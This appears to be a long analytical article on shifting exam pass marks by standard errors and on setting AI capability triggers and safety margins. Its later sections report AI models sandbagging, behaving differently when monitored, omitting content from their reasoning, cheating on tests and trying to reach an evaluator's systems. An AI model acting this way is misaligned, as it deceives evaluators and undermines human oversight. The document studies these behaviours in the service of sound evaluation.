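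harm of a wrong pass × chance the candidate is below standard = harm of a wrong failure × chance the candidate meets it

Rearranging this gives the ratio of the harms:

harm of a wrong pass ÷ harm of a wrong failure = chance the candidate meets the standard ÷ chance the candidate is below it

If every true score is equally likely before the exam, someone who scores one SEM above the standard has an 84.1% chance of having a true score that meets it and a 15.9% chance of having one below it. The ratio of these chances is 5.3, so raising the cut by one SEM is best if a wrong pass is 5.3 times as bad as a wrong failure. At two SEMs the chances are 97.7% and 2.3%, and the ratio is 43. Lowering the cut reverses the ratios, so a reduction of two SEMs is best if a wrong failure is 43 times as bad as a wrong pass.

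Real candidates' true scores cluster around an average, which changes the answer. These are the ratios for the invented exam, with its standard of 70, its SEM of 3 points and its reliability of 0.91:

| Shift | Error that must be worse | All true scores equally likely | Mean score 75 | Mean score 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two SEMs up | Wrong pass | 43 times | 50 times | 114 times |
| One SEM up | Wrong pass | 5.3 times | 6.5 times | 12 times |
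| None | Wrong pass | Equally bad | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| One SEM down | Wrong failure | 5.3 times | 3.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Two SEMs down | Wrong failure | 43 times | 24 times | 12 times |

When most candidates are competent, a score just above the standard probably belongs to a competent person, so a board must weigh wrong passes more heavily to justify raising the cut and needs less reason to lower it. If the mean were 65 instead of 75, most candidates would fall below the standard and the figures would swap, so that raising the cut by one SEM would need a ratio of 3.7 and lowering it by one would need 6.5.

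The implied ratio of the worse error's seriousness to the other's rises much faster than the shift in the pass mark. Moving the mark by two SEMs instead of one multiplies the ratio by about eight, and moving it by three gives a ratio of 740 if all true scores are equally likely. South Carolina lowered its maths cut by three SEMs in 1976. If its only reason had been to protect candidates from failing through bad luck, it would have been treating one wrong failure as worse than several hundred wrong passes.

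These ratios also assume that every wrong pass does the same harm, however far below the standard the candidate is. A more realistic assumption is that the harm grows with the distance. If the harm from wrong passes and wrong failures grows in direct proportion to distance, raising the cut by one SEM is best when each point below the standard matters 13 times as much as each point above it. For two SEMs, the ratio is 237. Near misses do little harm under this assumption, so a board needs an even stronger preference for avoiding wrong passes to justify the same shift.

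A defender of the one-SEM convention can use the same arithmetic to support it. If all true scores are equally likely, a board that considers a wrong pass three times as bad as a wrong fail should raise its cut by 0.67 SEMs, and one that considers it ten times as bad should raise it by 1.34. Nobody can measure the harms precisely enough to choose between those ratios, so one SEM is a sensible round number for a board that considers a wrong pass several times worse. Two SEMs are harder to defend this way.

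Evidence about practitioners can narrow the range a little. A 2024 review column in the journal of CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, summarises a study by Norcini and colleagues of 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a doctor's licensing exam scores was associated with 5.5% lower odds that a patient died in hospital. On an exam with a reliability of 0.91, one SEM is 0.3 standard deviations, which would correspond to a difference of about 1.7% in those odds. That difference is small for a single patient, but it would apply across the thousands of patients a doctor treats.

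The study cannot establish the ratio, because it found only a correlation and all the doctors in it had passed. Applying the result to people below the pass mark is therefore a guess. As Margolis and colleagues point out, nobody can observe how candidates who failed a licensing exam would have practised.

### Who pays for an imprecise exam

A shift counted in SEMs is larger on a less precise exam. Raising the pass mark fails more competent candidates, and lowering it puts the public at risk by licensing more incompetent ones. Candidates or the public therefore bear the consequences of the exam's imprecision, even though the board may have been able to fund a more precise exam.

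The objection is strongest for clinical exams, because much of the error comes from the examiners. *Borderline grades in high stakes clinical examinations* (Shulruf, Adelstein and colleagues, 2018) attributes the modest reliability of such exams partly to differences between examiners, which are greater than the differences between students. A candidate marked by a harsh examiner may then also face a higher pass mark because examiners disagree.

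Suppose the invented exam had an SEM of 6 points instead of 3, with the same candidates and a mean of 75. Its reliability would be 0.72. Raising the cut by one SEM would have these effects:

| SEM | Adopted cut | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 70 (recommended) | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 points | 73 (one SEM higher) | 0.8% | 12.9% |
| 6 points | 70 (recommended) | 6.6% | 9.4% |
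| 6 points | 76 (one SEM higher) | 1.5% | 25.0% |

With the larger SEM, a quarter of all candidates would be competent but fail. If the board lowered the cut by one SEM instead, 15.5% of candidates would pass without being competent, compared with 9.8% on the more precise exam.

The best reply is that a board with a fixed view of the harms should move the cut further when scores are less precise. If it raised the cut on the imprecise exam by only 3 points, it would pass more weak candidates than it had decided to tolerate. This justifies the larger shift once the exam exists, but not the exam's imprecision. A board that can make an imprecise exam look cautious by raising the cut also has less reason to spend money on improving it.

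The objection needs one correction, because lower reliability does not always mean a larger SEM. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* (Tighe, McManus and colleagues, 2010) compared two written papers of the exam that British hospital doctors take before specialist training. From late 2005 to 2008, the first paper had an average reliability of 0.91 and an SEM of 3.25 percentage points. The second had a lower reliability, 0.83, and a smaller SEM, 2.77 points.

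Only people who have passed the first paper can take the second, so their abilities vary less. This reduces the reliability without making anyone's score less accurate. Tighe and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 candidates taking an exam with a reliability of 0.9. When the 1,565 who passed took it twice more, the reliability fell to 0.70, but the SEM rose only from 3.07 to 3.18 points. A shift based on the SEM therefore does not grow just because the candidates are more alike. For the same reason, an exam body cannot shrink the shift by attracting a few very weak candidates, although they would make the exam's reliability look better.

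### Using the wrong standard error

A board with a good reason to allow for error can still choose the wrong measure of it. If the conditional SEM at the cut is 3.5 points and the board moves the cut by the average SEM of 3, it moves the cut by only 0.86 of the relevant SEM. If all true scores are equally likely, the implied ratio of harms falls from 5.3 to 4.1.

However, Margolis and colleagues warn that estimates of the conditional SEM can be imprecise when few people take an exam. The average SEM is fairly stable even in tiny groups. Across eight specialist medical exams with between 6 and 39 candidates, Tighe and colleagues found reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.94, but the SEMs all lay between 2.5 and 3.0 percentage points. A small programme may therefore do better with the average than with an unstable estimate at the pass mark, provided it says which it used.

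A less obvious mistake is to use the SEM to answer a question that belongs to another formula. There are three related standard errors:

| Question | Name | Formula | Invented exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do scores vary around a known true score? | Standard error of measurement | SD × √(1 − reliability) | 3.0 points |
| How uncertain is a true score estimated from an observed one? | Standard error of estimation | SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)) | 2.9 points |
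| How uncertain is a prediction of the next score from this one? | Standard error of prediction | SD × √(1 − reliability²) | 4.1 points |

Raising the cut by one SEM gives a candidate at the standard a 16% chance of passing. If a board instead wants to be 84% sure that anyone who scores at the cut is competent, it needs the standard error of estimation, applied to the estimated true score rather than the observed score.

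On the invented written exam, the two aims lead to almost the same cut, 73.0 and 72.7. The cuts differ more when an exam is less reliable and its standard is far from the average score. The invented clinical exam from the previous section has a standard of 88 marks, a standard deviation of 16 and a reliability of 0.75. If its average score is 110, adding one SEM gives a cut of 96, but a cut of 90 is enough for 84% confidence that a candidate at the cut meets the standard. At 96 the board would be 95% sure, which implies that it considers a wrong pass about 20 times as bad as a wrong failure.

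Morgan (2010) makes a slip of this kind in *Best Practices for Setting Placement Cut Scores in Postsecondary Education*, writing that if a student scores 70 on a test with an SEM of 3, 68% of repeat scores should fall between 67 and 73. That would be true if 70 were the student's true score. But luck affects the first score as well as the repeat, which makes the repeat harder to predict. On the invented exam with a mean of 75, only about 53% of repeat scores would fall in that range.

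Boards make a different mistake when they shift the cut by the SEM because they doubt the panel, as South Carolina's court in effect allowed. On the exam in the first section, the standard error of the panel's cut was 1 point and the SEM was 3, so such a board would move the cut three times as far as it should. If it wanted to allow for error in both the panel's cut and the candidates' scores, and the two were independent, the combined standard error would be √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points.

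The usual formula may understate the uncertainty in the panel's recommended pass mark because it leaves out the choice of method. *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) describes a national licensing exam for which 40 panelists used both the Angoff and Bookmark methods. In the Bookmark method, panelists go through the questions from easiest to hardest and mark the point after which a minimally competent candidate would probably no longer answer correctly. The Angoff method gave a cut of 59% of the marks and an expected pass rate of 75%, while the Bookmark method gave a cut of 55% and an expected pass rate of 87%.

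That gap of four percentage points is larger than one SEM on many written exams. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl advised giving more weight to the Angoff result, partly because it better matched what the training programmes expected of their students. They compared the quality of the two procedures, which is a better response to doubt about a panel than moving the pass mark by a fixed number of SEMs.

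A board also can't tell from doubt about its panel whether to raise or lower the pass mark. *Psychometrics for physicians* warns that inconsistent judges can set it too high or too low. FSBPT, the federation of American physical therapy boards, says that a group of experts may be too harsh or too lenient "by sheer accident", and asks for some flexibility in the cut. A board needs evidence that its panel erred in one direction before it moves the mark to correct the error, unless it is allowing for the unequal harms.

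### Allowances on top of allowances

Several people can each make a reasonable allowance for error without noticing the others' allowances. The PLAB test for doctors trained abroad has three margins besides the SEM, and California's examiners lowered a pass mark that their psychometrician had already reduced. Adding allowances together has a larger effect than it seems, because the implied ratio of harms rises steeply. If a panel and a board each add one SEM because they think a wrong pass is about five times as bad as a wrong failure, the final pass mark suits someone who thinks a wrong pass is 43 times as bad.

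Resits also favour the candidate. Margolis and colleagues cite research by Brian Clauser and others showing that wrong passes are more common when everyone taking an exam has already failed it. Lowering the cut compounds this effect. Under the earlier assumptions, a candidate with a true score of 67 on the invented exam has an 88% chance of passing within three attempts if the cut is 67.

Resits can also justify raising the cut. To give a candidate exactly at the standard an even chance of passing within three attempts, a board would have to reduce the chance of passing each attempt to about 21% by raising the cut 0.82 SEMs, to 72.5. According to Margolis and colleagues, Geisinger and McCormick accept resits as a reason for a higher cut because fewer people eventually pass wrongly, though more fail at first.

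Raising the pass mark for everyone is harsh on people who would otherwise have taken the exam only once. Some researchers have suggested raising it only for repeat attempts, but Margolis and colleagues point out that different standards may raise legal concerns about equal protection. Another option is to average a candidate's scores. The average of two sittings has an SEM of 2.1 points instead of 3, so it is better evidence than either score alone. But averaging penalises people who have studied since they failed, because it includes their old score.

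The allowance that resits already provide depends on how many candidates take them. The Connecticut study of teachers found that some candidates give up after one failure. A licensing body can check its own records to find how many candidates resit.

### A technical name for a decision about pass rates

Lowering a cut by one standard error of measurement sounds like a correction that statistics requires, so a board that simply wants more people to pass can use the phrase to avoid saying so. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl find that policymakers who do not understand a panel's results may fall back on intuition, choosing a cut near 70% or one that gives what they regard as a good pass rate. A table like the one Foley and Owens reproduce, with a pass rate beside each standard error, makes it easy to choose the pass rate first and then describe the choice in standard errors.

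Exam organisers can also use the SEM to put a precise figure on an adjustment made for reasons unrelated to random error. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are 'Deployment Ready' Using Standard Setting* reports that the pass mark for the community health worker test mentioned in the previous section was lowered by one SEM, partly because some trainees were unused to assessments and struggled with written tests. Those difficulties would lower a trainee's score at every sitting, so the SEM does not measure them. The organisers explained their reasons openly, but those reasons gave no basis for choosing one SEM rather than half or two.

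Geisinger and McCormick (2010) give the main defence of boards that depart from a panel's figure. They write, in a passage that Foley and Owens quote, that decision makers have "a responsibility and a right to consider factors beyond" the panel's recommendation. Their ten considerations include the harm that each kind of error does to society. On this view, moving the pass mark is a legitimate policy decision, and boards need not disguise it as a statistical one.

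That defence has limits. Geisinger and McCormick also say that boards should avoid adjusting a cut to reach a desired pass rate, and Davis-Becker and Buckendahl complain that Geisinger and McCormick give little guidance on how to use their ten considerations. An accreditor of nursing certificates, also quoted by Foley and Owens, is stricter about method and allows adjustments after a panel has finished only if they are well reasoned, methodical and psychometrically sound, and come with a justification. A shift of one SEM can meet that test if the board says which error it fears more and why.

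In *Practical Issues in Standard Setting Part I* (2024), Cizek and Mueller accept the board's authority to adjust a pass mark. The difficulty they see is that a board that dislikes the panel's figure also wants to respect the experts' work and avoid "an ad hoc, arbitrary adjustment". They prefer to tell the panel about the board's concerns before it starts.

They tried this in June 2023 with 18 panelists and the Bookmark method, for a health-related exam whose content had changed only modestly. The organisers marked the two places in the question booklet where a cut would have reproduced the highest and lowest pass rates of the previous decade. They told panelists to treat the marks as guidance and go outside them if the content of the questions justified it.

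Six panelists placed a bookmark beyond the second mark. The average recommendation fell from 109.2 in the first round to 105.6 in the last, and the standard deviation fell from 11.8 to 4.7. At the end, 16 panelists thought the result was about right and two thought it was too low. One of them would have preferred to make a first judgment before seeing the marks, because they had an instant influence.

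That comment identifies the method's weakness. Without a comparison panel that saw no marks, nobody can tell how much the marks influenced the rest of the panel. The method also brings past pass rates into the panel's work, so it may only move the problem to an earlier stage. Its advantage is that everyone knows what the board wanted and when it said so. A board worried about measurement error could likewise tell its panel in advance how it weighs the two errors and what shift it intends to apply.

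### What critics would do instead

The easiest remedy is to publish the effects of a shift in numbers of people instead of SEMs. On the invented exam, a board that raises its cut from 70 to 73 could say it expects to prevent 30 wrong passes and cause 82 wrong failures per 1,000 candidates. A single accuracy figure of the kind Margolis and colleagues recommend for lay boards would not be enough, because it would fall from about 91% to 86% without showing that the added errors are all competent candidates failing.

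Lengthening the exam reduces the SEM slowly, because halving it takes four times as many questions of the same quality. In Tighe and colleagues' study, the second exam paper had an SEM of about 3.6 percentage points with 150 questions, 3.3 with 180 and 2.8 with roughly 257. They estimated that it would need about 450 questions to reach a reliability of 0.9, which would lengthen it from one and a half days to two and a half.

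Retesting only the people near the cut costs less. *Making students' marks fair* recommends using a measure of error from generalizability theory to decide who needs a further test. Morgan would use the SEM to find students just below the cut for whom a retest might be worthwhile. On the invented exam, this would mean retesting everyone who scored from 67 up to 70 and passing those who then reached 70:

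| True score | One test, cut of 70 | Retest for scores from 67 up to 70 | One test, cut of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 (below standard) | 16% | 21% | 50% |
| 70 (just meets it) | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| 73 (above it) | 84% | 96% | 98% |

The retest gives a candidate at 73 nearly the same chance of passing as a lower cut would, while a candidate at 67 gains much less. It also helps a candidate exactly at the standard less than a lower cut would. It still favours candidates overall because only those who failed are retested, whereas the earlier scheme also retested people just above the cut.

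## What raising an AI capability trigger by one standard error would do

On every exam described so far, a high score earns permission to practise, so raising the cut protects the public. AI developers test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and on these tests a high score leads to restrictions. Raising the cut makes restrictions less likely and gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, so the developer would have to lower it to protect the public.

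### Which direction is cautious

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities in advance and link test results to decisions about a model. Thresholds in these frameworks are most commonly based on abilities, according to the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

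A capability trigger is a test result at which a developer must add safeguards, investigate further or hold back a model. A missed model has the dangerous ability but scores below the trigger, while a false alarm is a model that lacks the ability but reaches the trigger. A missed model resembles a wrong pass because something unsafe goes ahead, but it results from a score that is too low rather than too high.

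Other AI safety tests work like a licensing exam. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If a developer released a model only after its safeguards had resisted jailbreaking for a set number of hours, raising that number would protect the public.

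| Test | A high score leads to | Raising the cut favours |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | Permission to practise | The public |
| Dangerous-capability test | Restrictions on the model | The developer |
| Safeguard test | Permission to release | The public |

A developer may run two kinds of test on the same AI model, first to find out whether it could do harm and then to check that its safeguards hold. Adding one standard error to every cut score would make the first test more lenient and the second stricter.

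Published benchmarks also differ in whether a higher score is better or worse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight benchmarks, five of which generally give a model higher scores for refusing harmful requests. On *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, a higher score means more violations.

The comparison between licensing exams and capability triggers is original, as are the invented examples and calculations that follow.

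### A test of 100 tasks

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 independent tasks, such as steps in a cyberattack. It has decided that a model able to complete half of all tasks of this kind is dangerous, so the trigger is a score of 50%. The model's true success rate is the share it would complete over a very large number of such tasks. Its score on any 100 of them will differ somewhat, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference:

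standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. The table compares a model 5 points above the standard with one 5 points below it, if scores follow a bell curve:

| Trigger | Chance of missing a model at 55% | Chance of a false alarm for a model at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (one standard error lower) | 2% | 50% |
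| 50% (original) | 16% | 16% |
| 55% (one standard error higher) | 50% | 2% |
| 60% (two standard errors higher) | 84% | 0.1% |

Raising the trigger by one standard error makes the developer three times as likely to miss the more capable model. If the trigger rises by two, the developer misses that model about five times out of six. The harm ratios from the previous section also apply in reverse. If all true success rates are equally likely, a trigger one standard error higher suits someone who considers a false alarm about five times as bad as a missed model.

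These figures assume the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 tasks form 20 groups of five similar tasks, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error is then 8.7 points instead of 5, and the chance that the original trigger misses the model at 55% rises from 16% to 28%. Critics of Britain's general practice exam allege that it makes a similar mistake by counting three marks from one consultation as separate evidence.

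A developer can raise a trigger without announcing it. If a model scores 53%, the developer could argue that the score is within one standard error of the 50% trigger and so doesn't show that the model has crossed it. A developer who applies this argument consistently is using a trigger of 55%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers agree on capability thresholds when they design a test, so that they are "not debated during evaluation".

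The argument sounds reasonable because researchers rightly use it for another purpose. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), a study of heavily compressed models, counts an ability as demonstrated only if the score beats a baseline, such as guessing, by two standard errors. On some tasks, the compressed models had scored well by giving the same answer every time. The rule protects readers from exaggerated claims about what a model can do. Applying it to a safety test would mean treating a model as harmless until there is strong evidence that it isn't.

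### How long a raised trigger delays safeguards

Licensing candidates do not all improve month after month, but successive AI models do. If scores on the 100-task test rise by 2 points a month, a trigger that is 5 points higher fires, on average, two and a half months later:

delay = 5 points ÷ 2 points a month = 2.5 months

During that time, people can use models above the original standard without the extra safeguards. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded.

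The delay is rarely exactly two and a half months, because developers test models at intervals. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and each scores 12 points more than the last. Ignoring chance variation in scores, the higher trigger delays safeguards only if a release scores between 50% and 55%. There is a 5 in 12 chance of that, and that release then goes without safeguards for the full six months until the next one, so the average delay is still two and a half months.

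Frequent testing limits the harm, because a model that scores below the trigger by luck may have a successor that reaches it a month later. Suppose the developer tests monthly on fresh tasks, and three successive models have true success rates of 51%, 53% and 55%. The chance that all three score below the trigger is 2% if the trigger is 50%, and 26% if it is 55%.

### The case for raising a trigger

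The best argument for a higher trigger is that needless restrictions prevent useful work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that advanced models' abilities are dual-use. A model that could help someone break into a computer network can also help the network's owner find the weakness first, and a false alarm might stop the owner from using it. In discussing which AI systems should face outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says thresholds should balance reducing risk against allowing beneficial innovation.

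Frequent false alarms may also weaken trust in the rule. Staff who have delayed several launches over harmless models will probably resist the next delay, and managers may stop treating the trigger as binding. This is conjecture, but repeated testing does make false alarms common. If three monthly tests cover models with true success rates of 45%, 47% and 49%, all below the standard, a trigger of 50% has a 65% chance of producing at least one false alarm, compared with 18% for a trigger of 55%. Frequent testing therefore gives a developer a reason to raise its trigger, just as resits give a licensing board a reason to raise its cut.

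However, many of these false alarms do limited harm. If progress continues at 2 points a month, a false alarm for the model at 45% comes only two and a half months before restrictions would be justified. The argument for a higher trigger is stronger if progress has stalled, because a false alarm could then keep a harmless model restricted for years.

What the trigger sets off also matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes a sample statement about a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. In the sample, a score below 60%, the level science undergraduates achieve, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further testing, because answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. Since a false alarm on this test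 would lead only to some extra testing, there is good reason to keep the trigger low. Under at least one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reaching a test threshold is likewise a sign that a model "may have reached" a dangerous level.

Testing in two stages reduces both misses and false alarms. Suppose the developer lowers the 100-task trigger to 45% and uses it only to decide which models face another 400 tasks, with a final trigger of 50%. The chance of missing the model at 55% falls from 16% to about 4%, and the chance of a false alarm for the model at 45% falls from 16% to about 1%. The model at 45% would skip the longer test about half the time. A developer has a better case for a higher trigger if it must decide from a single score whether to hold a model back for months.

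### Setting the trigger with a panel

The invented trigger of 50% is arbitrary, whereas a panel of practitioners sets a licensing exam's pass mark. A few researchers have started to borrow methods from exams. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for medical AI models on 2,500 clinical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored them. The average answer met 10.19 criteria, so the researchers set the threshold at 10.

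Zheng and colleagues say this follows two established exam methods. In the contrasting-groups method, the pass mark separates the scores of candidates whom experts judge competent from the scores of those they judge incompetent. In the borderline-group method, it is typically the median score of candidates whom experts consider borderline. The *ClinConsensus* threshold has a looser basis than either, because it is the average score of a single group of doctors, most of them still residents. Their median score was 9, so at least half of the doctors' answers fell short of the threshold. Zheng and colleagues say the threshold is not a "pass/fail rule" for clinical use.

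A high score on *ClinConsensus* indicates competence, as it does on a licensing exam. Published examples of using exam methods to set a trigger for a dangerous ability are hard to find. In principle, an Angoff panel of biosecurity specialists could imagine a model only just able to give a novice serious help with a weapon, and estimate its chance of completing each task. Licensing panelists have usually trained or supervised beginners, but probably few of these specialists have watched a model give that kind of help. The sample test in *STREAM (ChemBio)* avoids this difficulty by using the measured score of real undergraduates.

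A developer with a sound recommended trigger would still have to decide how far to move it. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes measuring how averse stakeholders are to risk and converting this into a statistical confidence level, as is done in finance. This has an advantage over the exam convention, because the developer would base the size of the shift on stakeholders' stated views of the harms instead of choosing a round number of standard errors.

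### One model instead of thousands of candidates

A licensing board can estimate the effects of moving its pass mark from thousands of candidates' scores. A developer may test only a handful of models a year, so it can calculate the chance of missing a model whose true score is 55%, but it can't reliably estimate how likely a model is to have that true score. It can also use earlier models' results as evidence. A score of 49% is more likely to understate a model's ability if the previous model scored 52% and every new model has been better than the last.

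The shortage of models also makes exam statistics less reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models for each benchmark, which is many for AI research but few compared with the thousands of people in many exam datasets. They picked the 25 questions that best separated models in one half of the group and checked them on the other half. On one benchmark, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent power to separate models. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

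A licensing board's mistaken passes are spread across many people, but when a developer fails to detect a dangerous ability in one model, everyone who uses that model gets that ability.

Unlike an exam's SEM, which describes a group of candidates, the 5-point standard error in the 100-task example applies to one model and comes from the choice of tasks. A developer might instead estimate the standard error by running the model several times on the same 100 tasks, but this measures only the randomness in the model's answers. A model that always completes the same 55 tasks and always fails the other 45 would score 55% every time. The repeated runs would give a standard error of zero, although a different set of 100 tasks could easily have given a score of 50% or 60%.

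Models do not tire, so developers can make their tests much longer than any exam for people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that the standard error of measurement becomes vanishingly small on a long enough test. With 10,000 independent tasks, the standard error in the invented example would be half a point, and moving the trigger by that amount would hardly matter.

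However, a small standard error does not make the score accurate. *AILuminate* found that the largest source of error was the automated system that judges whether each answer is acceptable. If that system consistently misses correct answers to dangerous questions, adding questions will not correct the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a minimum reliability of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a developer can deploy a model. It also warns that a popular scale for judging agreement between human raters "has no special authority in AI evaluation". A one-SEM shift borrowed from licensing exams has no special authority there either.

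### Errors that push scores in one direction

The SEM allows only for random error. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that treating all error as random is fairly reasonable for people but that current AI systems systematically violate this assumption. A model's score can depend on how a tester phrases a question, which settings the tester chooses and what else is in the conversation. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms to the usual equation:

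observed score = true score + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

If a tester uses the same poor prompt for every task, averaging across tasks does not remove the loss. Suppose the model's true success rate is 55%, but it averages only 45% because the tester gives it unclear instructions and no suitable tools. With a trigger of 50%, its chance of scoring below the trigger rises from 16% to 84%. That chance is 98% if the trigger is raised to 55%, and still 50% if it is lowered to 45%.

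Lengthening the test from 100 tasks to 400 reduces the standard error to 2.5 points but raises the chance of missing this model at a trigger of 50% from 84% to 98%. The score would still be 10 points too low, and the developer would be more confident in it. The right correction is to prompt the model better, or to lower the trigger by 10 points if the loss is known. The standard error doesn't measure that loss, just as it didn't measure the effect of the software failures on California's bar exam.

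A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Some models can deliberately score below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's December 2025 report as finding that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they attempted it spontaneously.

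A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. Models sometimes perform differently when monitored, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Testers who read a model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging therefore have less assurance than before.

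*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measured willingness to cheat rather than ability. If ability scores behaved similarly, a correction worked out on one model could be badly wrong for the next.

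Developers do not yet publish the information needed to make such a correction. In Anthropic's own analysis, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed or in which direction.

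Scores can also be too high. AISI has caught models cheating in its capability tests, and a model that finds the answers by cheating will seem better at the tasks than it is. In one cybersecurity test that a setup error had made impossible, a model tried to reach the institute's own systems by running code on an outside service. Success would have inflated the score for the intended task, but it would also have been evidence of real hacking ability, so raising the trigger to allow for this kind of cheating would be a mistake.

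Examining the pattern of answers is more useful than moving the trigger. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones may be holding back on some of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of harmful requests by telling models to be as cautious as possible on selected questions, which made them look safer than they were. Their check caught at least 80% of these cases. They set the check to also flag the most unusual 10% of ordinary models, and called that rate a policy choice about how many models an auditor would re-examine needlessly. A model that holds back equally on every question can escape the check. Catching it requires an earlier estimate of the same model's ability, which a developer testing a new model does not have.

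## How AI developers and regulators allow for measurement error

The main rules and company policies for advanced AI models allow for measurement error in favor of safety. Developers are supposed to act before they are sure that a model is dangerous, which has the same effect as lowering the capability level that triggers action. But these policies don't state the allowance in standard errors, and most don't quantify it at all.

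### The safety margin in the European Code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to fulfil them. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

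A developer that signs the Code defines tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must then include a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's capabilities improve. The assessment may be wrong, which is more likely if testers failed to bring out everything the model can do or if similar assessments have been inaccurate before. The safeguards may fail because someone gets round them or switches them off.

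The rule gives no size, unit or formula for the margin. Random error presumably counts as an uncertainty in the assessment, but it is only a small part of what the margin has to cover. On the invented test of 100 tasks from the previous section, a model is dangerous at 50% and the standard error is 5 points. Suppose scores rise by 2 points a month and the next test is three months away, which calls for an allowance of 6 points. Suppose also that later testing has shown first scores to be 6 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between models. A developer that allows one standard error for the remaining uncertainty would calculate:

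remaining uncertainty = √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 points

trigger = 50 − 6 − 6 − 6.4 = 31.6%

The trigger falls by more than 18 points, whereas allowing one standard error for random error alone would lower it by 5. Even the larger reduction doesn't account for the chance that safeguards fail, which is hard to express as a test score.

Before releasing a model, the developer must give details of its margin to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk. The AI Office can therefore compare companies' margins, but each company chooses its own.

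### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if Google added no protections. Google sets an alert threshold below each level to flag a model that may reach that level before Google's next full assessment.

Google calls the gap a safety buffer and does not publish its size. The right size depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. If scores on the invented test rose 2 points a month, a developer that tests every six months would need an alert threshold of 38% to get a warning before scores passed a critical level of 50%. If it tested every two months, 46% would be enough. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate.

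When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan before adding any new safeguards. If the model is far from that level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold".

This rule makes sense because an alarm that has gone off for a harmless model will probably go off for every later model too, so it no longer helps Google decide which ones to examine closely. But the rule also allows Google to raise a threshold after seeing a score that it would rather not act on. British guidance on medical exams tries to prevent a similar problem by telling boards to settle their policy on adjustments in advance. If Google published the old and new thresholds and the evidence for each change, outsiders could judge whether it had corrected a bad test or avoided an inconvenient result.

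### Models that OpenAI cannot rule out

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company intends to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but, again, does not say how large they are. For example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The developer then has to show that a model is below the threshold before treating it as such.

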